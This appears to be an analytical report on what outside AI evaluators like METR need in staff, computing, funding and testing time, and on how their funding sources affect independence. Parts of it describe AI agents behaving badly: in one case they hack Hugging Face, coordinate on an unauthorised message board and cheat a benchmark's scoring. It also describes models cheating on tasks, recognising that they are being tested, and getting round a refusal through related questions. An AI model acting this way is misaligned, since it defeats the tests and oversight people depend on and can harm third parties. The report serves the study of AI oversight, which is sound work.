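Three well-known researchers joined METR in 2026: Joe Benton from Anthropic, Josh Engels from Google DeepMind, and Ryan Greenblatt, previously of Redwood Research. All three were on METR's list of technical staff in November.

Each of these hires added to METR's staff, but not all of them added to the number of people doing outside testing. Benton and Engels brought skills from the developers to an outside evaluator. Greenblatt came from another organization that examines developers' safeguards, so the field stayed the same size, though the move may still have been worthwhile if METR offered better projects or access. METR also hired new PhDs, which adds people without taking them from another safety team, but new PhDs probably need more training.

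Benton, whose reasons are the clearest, left Anthropic's safety team in late August and explained the decision two weeks later in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Benton believed that competition was pushing every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and was pessimistic about slowing AI progress "while the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies". Benton saw working at METR as a way to help change that and to show that independent checks were possible.

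Anthropic's offer of employee-like access came too late to explain Benton's departure. Amodei proposed embedding evaluators on September 12, after Benton had left, and Anthropic announced METR's access only in October. If access played a part, it must have been the access METR already had through its pilot with four developers and its tests of Anthropic's monitoring. In August METR published its investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, which Benton cited as one of the reasons for concern.

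Public attention to METR is no more convincing as an explanation for Benton's departure. The New York Times had profiled METR in April, and TIME named Barnes one of the 100 most influential people in AI on August 27, at about the time Benton left. A researcher is unlikely to resign because of a magazine list published that week. Attention over several months might have made METR seem more important or more likely to get results, but Benton cited the danger from AI and the secrecy around it, and mentioned neither article.

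Benton's case suggests that limited access can both help and hurt recruitment. Benton joined METR partly because outsiders had too little access. But someone who wants to show that independent checks can work would have little reason to join an evaluator that no developer would let in. METR probably benefited in recruiting from having enough access to do serious work while the public still had very little. One researcher's account can't establish this, and Engels and Greenblatt may have had quite different reasons for joining.

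If access does attract staff, the formula from the previous section underestimates the effect of access. In the earlier example, four people with 10 working days completed one sixth of an assessment with limited access and one third with full access. Suppose two qualified people also joined the team because of the full access. The six people would provide 60 person-days and complete half of the assessment. Half of the gain would come from the extra staff, but the developer's decision to grant access would have caused all of it. Someone who looked only at the team before the change would see that it was short of people, but not that limited access was the reason.

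Evaluation organizations could also lose staff to the developers that give them access. Embedded evaluators spend months with people who can offer them jobs, and the developer gets an unusually good look at their work. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who receives an offer of four times the salary, plus equity, from the company under evaluation. The example is fictional and deliberately extreme, but METR could also struggle to match less generous offers. It could lose people after training them and arranging their access, so evaluation organizations might reasonably want a waiting period before a developer can hire anyone who has assessed it.

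Hiring after October 2026 will be better evidence than earlier moves. METR had 35 people in August and at least 38 in November, but the difference is small, the two figures were counted differently, and at least one of the new people had agreed to join before Anthropic announced the new access.

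## What an evaluation costs in computing, test material and expert time

Evaluators need a model to run, tasks to run it on and human results to compare it with. Someone also has to read what the model did, and the evaluator has to keep the developer's confidential material safe. All of this costs money, and some of it takes the time of experts who could have been working on another evaluation. Extra money does much less to make up for a shortage of expert time.

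METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) listed capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring as its three main lines of work. METR thought each could make good use of about $5 million in 2026.

### Running the model

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 21,730 runs, which covered nine models and nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), cost $40,000, or less than $2 each. Some benchmarks cost far more than that average suggests. A single pass through GAIA, which tests general-purpose assistants, costs up to $2,829, according to Hugging Face. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 per agent, including $1,320 for another model to grade the work.

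Spending more doesn't reliably get better results. On one set of web tasks, an agent that cost $1,577 succeeded 40% of the time, while another with a different model and different scaffolding cost $171 and succeeded 42% of the time. An evaluator could save a lot by knowing in advance which setup performs well for less money, but with a new model it usually has to try several to find out.

An agent that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt, so evaluators repeat tests, which raises the cost. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed on all eight runs. Running the leaderboard's tests eight times each would have cost about $320,000. With older question-and-answer benchmarks, researchers could cut the computing by a factor of 100 or more and still rank the models in nearly the same order. With agent benchmarks,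 they have cut it by a factor of 3.5 at most.

Money can cover most of this, and developers often supply the credits. Even $320,000 is less than half a percent of the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in 2026. People still have to do some of the work because test environments break. On two of the leaderboard's benchmarks, about 40% of runs hit errors in the environment, and someone has to decide whether such a run counts.

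### Building tasks and setting human baselines

A test task needs instructions, a computer environment to work in and a way to score the result. Scoring is easy to get wrong. In the original version of τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks.

An evaluator can pay outsiders to do some of this work. In December 2023, METR offered bounties for ideas, detailed specifications and well-tested implementations of hard tasks. Its staff presumably still had to check the submissions, which takes much of the same expertise as writing a task.

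Some test material is expensive. A hard computer security test may need an unpublished software flaw, because a model could have read about a known one during training. Such a flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, more than all of the leaderboard's runs combined, and it loses much of its value as test material once somebody publishes it.

Evaluators also need human baselines, which record how skilled people do on the same tasks. Without them, it is hard to tell from a score of 60% whether a model could replace an engineer. METR's RE-Bench has seven research engineering tasks with a limit of eight hours each, and its baseline uses 71 attempts by experts. If every attempt lasted the full eight hours, the experts worked 568 hours, which would cost about $85,000 at $150 an hour. The computing for one pass through the seven tasks costs only $140 to $840. However, an evaluator can reuse the baseline,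 so its cost per evaluation falls with each new model until the tasks become too easy.

The $150 rate comes from a later METR study of the NanoGPT Speedrun, where METR found a cheaper way to set a baseline. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the contest's most active contributors and separately asked the model Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind each past improvement. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each one-percent speedup, or about $2,500. METR called the figure very uncertain.

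Six models then attempted the same task with a spending limit of $10,000. If the limit applied to each model, METR was prepared to spend up to $60,000 on the task. Interviewing the contributors costs much less than hiring people to repeat months of work, but it relies on the contributors' memory, and most of their time had gone into ideas that failed.

### Why stronger models cost more to test

In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. By November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues had measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, roughly tenfold a year, models would reach 270 hours in late 2027.

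Evaluators need tasks at least that long to measure such models. The table assumes 100 tasks, three human attempts at each and the same $150 an hour:

| Length of each task | One human attempt | All 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $150 | $45,000 |
| 27 hours | $4,050 | about $1.2 million |
| 270 hours | $40,500 | about $12 million |

METR could pay the second bill and perhaps the third, but finding enough experts would be harder. The 270-hour tasks would take 81,000 hours in all, or a year's work for about 46 experts, and the models would have improved again by the time the experts finished.

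An evaluator can avoid some of this expense by estimating how long a task would take instead of paying people to do it. Newsroom America reported that METR's November update added tasks with estimated lengths far longer than those in the original set. This seems a sensible compromise, but any error in the estimates carries over into the time horizon.

Old tasks also saturate, meaning models succeed at nearly all of them and the scores no longer distinguish one model from another. This is part of why METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol had such a wide range. In *The situation we are in*, Haggstrom quotes a complaint that METR and similar organizations were "woefully under-resourced" and struggling to build benchmarks fast enough. Saturation makes evaluators replace tasks sooner, so they spread the cost of each baseline over fewer evaluations.

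Measuring reliability takes even more resources. Someone who wants to give a model dangerous work might care about the tasks it completes 99% of the time, not half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring this would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and to get reliable baselines for. Broken tasks would also matter more, because even a perfect model scores only 99% if one task in a hundred is impossible.

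Cheating adds labor because a passing score no longer shows that the model did the task. Someone has to check how the model passed, decide whether that was allowed, and often repair the task. A model that recognizes a test creates a similar problem, since its good behavior may not carry over to real use. In both cases the evidence is in the transcripts, which record what the model did and, if evaluators have enough access, how it reasoned.

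### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym hacked Hugging Face over several days. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR conducted an outside investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, who was on contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work and is one of the few publications to include the cost of an evaluation.

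The investigators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on July 29, including what the agents had done, how they had reasoned and whether they had tried to hide it. The plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices. After the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together and noted gaps in it, OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August. They published their report on August 26.

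On the first two visits, the outside testers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The testers already had some of these, so their total came to about 1,300. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another on a message board the agents were not supposed to have. Nine OpenAI researchers answered the testers' questions in some depth.

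About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the benchmark scored them. Many had impossible tasks, which pushed them to look for ways to cheat. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the benchmark's tasks are impossible to complete by the intended method. The faulty test material therefore contributed to the incident and also made the scores harder to interpret.

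METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the investigators free credits, of which they used about $400,000 in the six days. Three people working for six days, or 18 person-days, would cost roughly $23,000 to $41,000 in salary at the $286,000 to $503,000 a year that METR advertised for an evaluation job. This estimate leaves out the writing and the work between visits. Even if all three had worked every weekday from the agreement to publication, their salaries would have come to about $82,000 to $144,000, far less than the credits.

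METR estimates that a rigorous two-month investigation would cost more than $10 million. At the rate of the August visits, about $67,000 a day, two months of working days would cost about $2.8 million. If nearly all of METR's estimate is for credits, it must expect to spend more than three times as much per day as in August.

The questions that Wijk and colleagues had to leave out may explain some of the difference. They didn't examine how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Answering these questions would probably take many new experiments as well as more reading. One such investigation would cost twice what METR wanted for a whole line of work in 2026.

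More money would not have solved every problem. The investigators couldn't run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

### Using models to read transcripts

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged three million tokens and a person could read 20,000 an hour, one transcript would take 150 hours to read. Reading all 1,300 would occupy about 110 people for a year, around three times METR's staff.

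The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed trees of other agents. OpenAI sped this up by raising the investigators' rate limit tenfold between the first visit and the last. Using agents saves person-days but uses more credits. Wijk and colleagues considered a similar investigation completely infeasible in the same time without them.

The agents' work was noticeably worse than careful human reading. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators took some time to catch some of the errors, and they expect that others remain. They thought a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

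The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and often didn't put the most important findings near the top. If each of the three investigators could check 100 pages a day, a thousand pages would take them more than three days, over half their time on site. They checked samples and had to trust the agents to a substantial extent for the rest.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts also created a kind of conflict of interest, because it was OpenAI's model and about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on it. It tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to say explicitly that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

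Using another company's model would reduce this problem, but OpenAI would presumably be reluctant to let a competitor's system process its unreleased models' reasoning. An evaluator could instead run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines. It would need enough computing power and security, and the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones. For less sensitive material, it might be worth the extra credits to have two unrelated models read the same transcripts and have people review the cases where the models disagree.

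Models are also weak at some of the judgments evaluators need. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It is probably safer to use models to look for a specific, well-defined event than to decide which events matter.

### Security

Confidential transcripts and unreleased models make an evaluator a target for attackers. METR (2026) reports that thieves stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and used about $600,000 worth of credits, although the key worked only on public models. That is 50% more than the Hugging Face investigation used. METR was accustomed to heavy use and strange error messages from its own tests. It also wasn't paying for the credits, so it received no bill to alert it, and it had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

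In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. It turned off nearly all of its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone. Any evaluation that needed the data presumably had to wait. METR has since hired a security lead and bought more help from outside consultants, and it plans to hire a full-time security engineer. A cyberforensics specialist at METR's advertised salary would cost about as much per year as the credits for the Hugging Face investigation.

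Working on the developer's premises can move part of this cost to the developer. OpenAI will provide the devices, workspace and computing for a six-week assessment at its premises starting in December 2026, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Working on site might also be the only practical way for an evaluator with a small security team to handle the most sensitive material.

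### How far money can replace experts

Money can buy computing and security outright, and it can pay contractors to write software or attempt tasks for a baseline, but experienced people still have to choose the tests and judge the results. Take the 120-person-day assessment from earlier and divide it up, again with made-up numbers:

| Work | Person-days without help | Person-days with contractors and AI agents |
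|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | 20 | 5 |
| Building tasks and arranging baselines | 30 | 15 |
| Reading transcripts | 40 | 15 |
| Choosing tests and judging results | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 120 | 65 |

Four people with 10 working days could now complete about 62% of the assessment instead of a third. Over a year, the imaginary organization with 2,750 person-days could do 42 assessments instead of about 23. Even if outside help eliminated all the other work, the remaining 30 person-days per assessment would limit it to about 91.

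If each of the 42 extra assessments needed $400,000 worth of credits, as the Hugging Face investigation did, together they would cost about $17 million a year. That is more than the organization would pay its 25 technical staff even if each earned $503,000. Most assessments would probably need less, but an evaluator that relies on AI agents to make up for a shortage of people could run short of credits instead.

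## Who pays evaluators and how payment affects independence

The developer under test often supplies the credits, as OpenAI did for the Hugging Face investigation. Evaluators must still pay salaries, and they differ in whose money they will take. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, Apollo Research generally asks the companies it tests to pay a market rate, and Goodfire has taken investment from Anthropic.

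### Where the money comes from

Nonprofit evaluators get most of their money from donations. METR got its first large-scale funding through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED, and its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Redwood Research has a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks and tests models, lists $22.7 million from the same foundation in October 2026 as the largest entry in *Funders*. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, the foundation also recommended a grant of about $2.2 million to Apollo Research.

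One foundation has supported at least three organizations in a small field. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that funding for the outside evaluations in developers' system cards was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

Some evaluators receive donations from employees of AI developers. Under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce publishes the share of its revenue that comes from these donations. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, and none came from the companies themselves.

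METR has become stricter about such gifts. In the fundraising appeal mentioned earlier, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from employees of AI companies, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made by frontier company employees or at their direction.

Governments pay for some of the work. METR gets a small part of its income from a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. It also lists the British AISI among its supporters. In February 2026, SecureBio (2026) announced that the European AI Office had chosen it to develop tests for biological threats, as part of a consortium led by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. SecureBio already had an award from the US government's testing center.

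What developers pay evaluators is harder to trace. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all of its outside assessors direct payment, subsidized model use or both, and that some decline. Apollo Research generally requests "fair market value". SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and refuses funding for other assessments, and its public reports disclose which arrangement applied. For example, OpenAI covered the costs of SecureBio's evaluation of GPT-5.5. Transluce's policy allows paid evaluations, but the organization had done none by November 2026.

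The size of these fees is mostly unknown. OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with assessors, and one excerpt makes the agreement's terms confidential. An evaluator that signed such an agreement could presumably disclose that OpenAI had paid, as SecureBio does, but would need permission to disclose how much.

Developers also give evaluators free credits and other in-kind support. METR uses its free tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Transluce is accepting in-kind support, but no payment, for its pilot at OpenAI. Industry money can also reach evaluators through an intermediary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, according to its *Latest from the FMF*, and the test has since been used as an outside evaluation of OpenAI's models.

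The for-profit evaluators have investors. Apollo Research began as a nonprofit project and announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) named ten investors in its first funding round, none of them an AI developer. Irregular raised $80 million in 2025 in a round led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Irregular's announced investors did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, but Sequoia has also invested in OpenAI.

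Goodfire is the exception. Anthropic bought a stake in the company, which now assesses Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, from the inside. Anthropic invested in the $50 million round described in Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. It was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company, according to Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think*. Goodfire had earlier received money from a fund that Menlo runs with Anthropic. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* doesn't name Anthropic among the investors in the company's next round, which raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation.

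Some evaluators also sell products. Apollo Research sells tools for monitoring AI agents. Transluce makes Docent, a tool for analyzing what agents did. More than 25 organizations have used Docent, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. When Transluce set out to raise $11 million, earned revenue made up about 20% of its funding.

| Evaluator | Main support | Support from developers | Developer with a stake |
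|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations; a small European contract | Free credits, no payment | None (nonprofit) |
| Transluce | Donations; earned revenue; a European contract | Computing and workspace for the OpenAI pilot, no payment | None (nonprofit) |
| SecureBio | Donations; US and European contracts | Fees for some assessments | None (nonprofit) |
| Apollo Research | Investors; fees; products; some philanthropy | Generally asks for market-rate fees | None among its named investors |
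| Irregular | Investors | OpenAI offered payment; whether Irregular took it is not public | None among its announced investors |
| Goodfire | Investors; products | Investment from Anthropic | Anthropic |

### How support could affect findings

An evaluator that depends on fees may worry that a harsh report will lose it the next contract. Without falsifying anything, it could word a finding more gently or decide that an awkward question was out of scope. Apollo Research has a lot to lose if a harsh report ends its work with OpenAI. The two have done several joint research projects, and Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI.

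The usual safeguard is a rule that payment can't depend on the results. OpenAI and SecureBio both have one, and Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) includes one too. Apollo Research also refuses separate grants and investments from organizations it evaluates. The payment rules prevent a developer from withholding the fee after a bad report, but the developer can still hire a different evaluator next time.

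SecureBio provides some evidence that an evaluator can resist this pressure. In April 2026 it was waiting to hear about a grant from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI and has almost the same board as the company. The grant, eventually $17.2 million, was for a separate SecureBio division that detects disease outbreaks. While the grant was pending, SecureBio's AI division published an evaluation of GPT-5.5 that documented a range of concerns. On several benchmarks, the model appeared to refuse a dangerous question but then gave much the same information by answering a closely related one.

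This is only one case, and nobody knows what SecureBio would have written without a grant pending. People at SecureBio have said that they worry less about explicit pressure than about a gradual drift toward generosity, which would be hard to notice from inside. They have also said that developers' control over access is a bigger problem than the fees. That seems right, because even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be lenient if it needs the developer to invite it back.

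Dependence on free tokens is a similar problem, and METR's policy of refusing money does little to reduce it. METR also uses these tokens for its everyday research, so a developer that withdrew them could disrupt work unrelated to its own models.

METR discloses the free tokens it receives and gets them from several developers, which limits the influence any one developer could have. It could also afford to buy some tokens, although a $10 million investigation would use 14% of the funding commitments it raised in 2026. An unreleased model may not have a price, in which case the developer still decides how much testing the evaluator can do, regardless of who pays.

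Social and career ties became a political issue in September 2026. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives saw the existing safety groups as too closely tied to the top AI companies. Critics also singled out people at METR for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long funded work on AI risk. A lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Curi also mentioned Benton's move from Anthropic to METR.

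METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community has always been small and that former employees of the developers are well suited to evaluating models. These points are reasonable but don't fully answer the criticism, because a person can want to stay on good terms with a former colleague, a future employer or a spouse's organization without receiving any money.

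The two criticisms also imply opposite errors, since ties to the companies might make an evaluator too reassuring and ties to a movement worried about catastrophe might make it too alarming. These biases wouldn't necessarily cancel out, and a reader can't tell from an evaluator's connections which is stronger. METR's review of Anthropic's claims about automated research doesn't clearly fit either criticism, because it was reassuring on one point and critical on another.

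Most formal safeguards deal with financial ties. Apollo Research keeps anyone with a financial interest in a developer off evaluations of that developer. Transluce does the same for significant interests, including those held through a spouse or dependent. A spouse's seat on a nonprofit board isn't obviously a financial interest, so a rule like this might lead to disclosure without recusal. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cool-off periods among its protocols, which may reduce the risk that the hope of a job influences evaluators.

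Under METR's own, broader test, a conflict exists if a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies this test to the whole field and thinks the field fails it. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman illustrates how this might look to the public by imagining oil companies in place of the AI companies, with a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paying for the inspectors.

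The last of the four routes, funding from donors whose wealth depends on AI shares, may become more important. Stan reported that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. That is one interested party's projection, but Transluce already gets nearly a third of its revenue from Anthropic employees, whose ability to give presumably depends partly on the value of their shares. Epoch AI keeps part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, reasoning that gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most.

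Donors who made their money at an AI company that presents itself as careful might prefer to fund evaluators who share that view of it. Those evaluators would then grow faster than others, even if nobody altered a report. This bias is more plausible than an evaluator softening a report to protect its donors' share price, which seems unlikely. Few evaluations could change a company's value that much, and someone who mainly wanted a higher share price would have little reason to fund testers.

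As safeguards, Transluce publishes the percentages, refuses funding that gives a donor editorial control, and holds no shares in developers. METR's ban goes further, but it covers only money from current employees. A former employee or an early investor could have just as much wealth in the same shares. Closing that gap would require evaluators to investigate their donors' portfolios and might exclude many of the people most willing to fund this work.

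### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Several AI company leaders called in September 2026 for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. The evaluators responded on September 18 with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people had signed it at publication, and Transluce's *Governance* later gave the number as more than 200. The letter has five conditions:

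1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent. Frontier developers don't own or govern them, have no other significant commercial business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
2. Each developer embeds several organizations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to limited, temporary redactions, and can speak directly to the company's board.
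4. Developers can't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can be confident of keeping their funding after reaching them.
5. Evaluators get access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees.

The first condition allows developers to pay for evaluations but is stricter about other business, and some evaluators might have trouble meeting it. Apollo Research wants to sell its monitoring tools first to companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents. If OpenAI became a large customer, Apollo would have other business with a company it was assessing. Apollo's published norms exclude grants and investments from such companies but don't mention product sales. Anthropic's stake in Goodfire may be too small to count as ownership. The letter doesn't define "significant" or say how large a stake would be too much.

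Some signers have an interest in the conditions, several of which would give their organizations more access and steadier funding. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, and staff of METR and SecureBio also signed. That interest doesn't make the conditions wrong, and the signers also include academics, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who don't work for these evaluators.

No source of money currently meets the fourth condition in full. A developer can stop paying fees or supplying credits. Donations are less at risk if a developer gets angry, but a donor can lose interest, and a government can end a contract. An evaluator with several years of donations in the bank comes closest to meeting the condition.

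### Evidence from pollution audits and bank supervision

Other industries have tried removing companies' control over their auditors' pay. The best experiment is reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013). Certain industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers worked with the state regulator for two years on a sample of 473 plants and randomly selected about half for a different system.

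Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, instead of letting plants choose their own, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent inspectors then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

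Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one. This supports Bak-Coleman's view that structure matters more than individuals' intentions, and it makes evaluators' personal assurances, even sincere ones, less reassuring.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI. The Gujarat auditors were little known to the public and sold a certificate that plants needed by law, whereas METR's main asset is its reputation, which one exposed falsehood could destroy. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effect of the central pool from the effects of the repeat inspections and the random assignment.

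Random assignment would be difficult with only a handful of evaluators. If a developer needs a biological assessment and SecureBio is the only suitable organization with available staff, the assignment can't be random. Unlike the plants in Gujarat, developers can also decline to be evaluated.

Repeat checks are more promising. A second evaluator could rerun a sample of the first one's tests on the same model, much as the inspectors returned to the same chimneys. If this added 10% to the labor of each 120-person-day assessment, the imaginary organization with 2,750 person-days a year could do about 21 assessments instead of 23, which seems a reasonable tradeoff. Repeat checks would work best for automated tests, because a judgment about whether a company's safety argument is convincing can't be rerun in the same way.

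Compulsory charges can pay for oversight, as they do in bank supervision. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets nearly all of its money from charges on those banks, based mainly on their size. The European Central Bank also charges the banks it supervises. A bank that dislikes an examiner's conclusions can't withhold the money, so a charge of this kind would do much to meet the forum's fourth condition.

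Compulsory fees don't help much if companies can choose their supervisor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some American lenders could switch between federal regulators by changing charter type. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. Another lender, Washington Mutual, provided 12 to 15% of that office's revenue, and a US Senate investigation later found the office had been far too lenient with it. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office.

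This problem could be worse in AI because there are so few companies to charge. If four frontier developers shared the cost equally, each would provide 25% of the budget, a considerably larger share than Washington Mutual provided. The law would have to set the amount and let someone other than the developer choose the evaluator. Even then, the charge would bring in money faster than evaluators could find qualified people.

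### Whether refusing fees keeps evaluators small

An evaluator that refuses developers' money gives up income from some of the richest companies in the world. If money were the main limit on its work, this would mean fewer staff and less testing. Apollo Research gave roughly this reason for becoming a for-profit company. It expected demand for its work to keep growing and thought it would struggle to meet that demand at scale as a nonprofit.

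METR's refusal to take fees probably doesn't reduce its testing much at present, because it lacks staff more than money. Another $5 million in fees would mostly add to funds that METR already has trouble using to hire experienced staff. It could spend the fees on credits or contractors, but donations could pay for those too.

An evaluator's source of money can affect how many people it attracts. As a for-profit company, Apollo Research can offer employees equity, which METR can't. This may help it recruit people whom METR can't. But the shares will be valuable only if the business grows, and some of its best potential customers are the developers it evaluates, which gives Apollo Research a conflict of interest that METR doesn't have.

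Fees also affect what the existing staff work on. If developers paid for all 2,750 of the imaginary organization's person-days, they would strongly influence which models it tested and which questions it asked. With donations, it could turn down a routine job and investigate something no developer would pay for. Transluce similarly says it seeks donations so that it can put the public interest first when commercial incentives favor something else. This freedom matters more when staff are scarce, because each person-day spent on a less important question is unavailable for a more important one.

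There is also an argument for charging developers. FAR.AI charges for its services to avoid subsidizing private companies, according to *We are committed to transparency*. A developer that gets free testing has little reason to ask for less of it, and donors pay for something a very rich company could easily afford. An evaluator could reduce this problem by charging for routine tests and using donations for its more critical work, but it would then be scrutinizing developers that are also its customers.

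Donations might be enough to fund a much larger field. If METR grew to ten times its August size, the growth Parikh wanted for the whole field, and paid each of its 350 people $503,000, salaries would total about $176 million a year. That is less than half a percent of the $40 billion a year that Berger expects from AI wealth. Evaluators could then keep refusing developers' money, but much of their funding would come from the developers' shareholders.

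## What longer testing windows achieve

Donations can pay for more evaluators but can't give them more time with an unreleased model, because the developer decides when outside testing starts and when the model comes out. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with EU law, treats 20 business days as the minimum for most model evaluations, but evaluators have usually had less time than that.

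### How long evaluators have had

Developers and evaluators don't always publish the length of a testing window, so the record is incomplete:

| Model | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Outside evaluators, including Apollo Research and AISI for Sonnet 4.5 | About a week |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | About 16 working days to preliminary results |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days of testing |
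| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Apollo Research | At most 8 working days before release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | METR | Not public |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | 10 working days |

The figure for the two Sonnet models comes from Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They found no frontier developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days for testing.

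The table shows no clear sign of the shrinking windows that some testers described to Axios in July 2026. Anthropic gave METR about twice as long to test Opus 5.5 as it had given evaluators for the Sonnet models. But the table covers only a few evaluators, and those with the shortest windows may publish the least.

The evidence before GPT-4.5's release was also thin. In February 2025, METR thought the model was unlikely to pose large risks, but it based this mainly on its general understanding of such models. Its preliminary tests and OpenAI's results were not enough to rule out all large-scale risks, according to a copy of METR's post on Longterm Wiki.

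The number of days can also overstate how much testing an evaluator can do if it shares a rate-limited connection. For example, if five evaluators split a connection equally and each could use its full capacity, a 10-day window gives each the equivalent of two days of testing at full capacity.

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can usually find only obvious problems, using basic prompting and public benchmarks. They rarely have time to design new tests, build special scaffolding or rerun tests that failed. With 20 days or more, they can do these things and repeat tests often enough for reliable statistics. This argument depends on staffing staying constant, so that longer access means more hours of expert work. That may not be true for an evaluator with several developers waiting.

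### Two evaluations without a clear answer

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026, before the model's full release on July 9. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article about the model's preview, called the evaluation inconclusive.

METR blamed the model's cheating, not a shortage of time, credits or staff. Once it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several informative long tasks, so the first limit it reached was its method, which could no longer answer the question. OpenAI had to approve METR's post, so the lack of any complaint about time is weak evidence that METR had enough, but METR's explanation fits its results.

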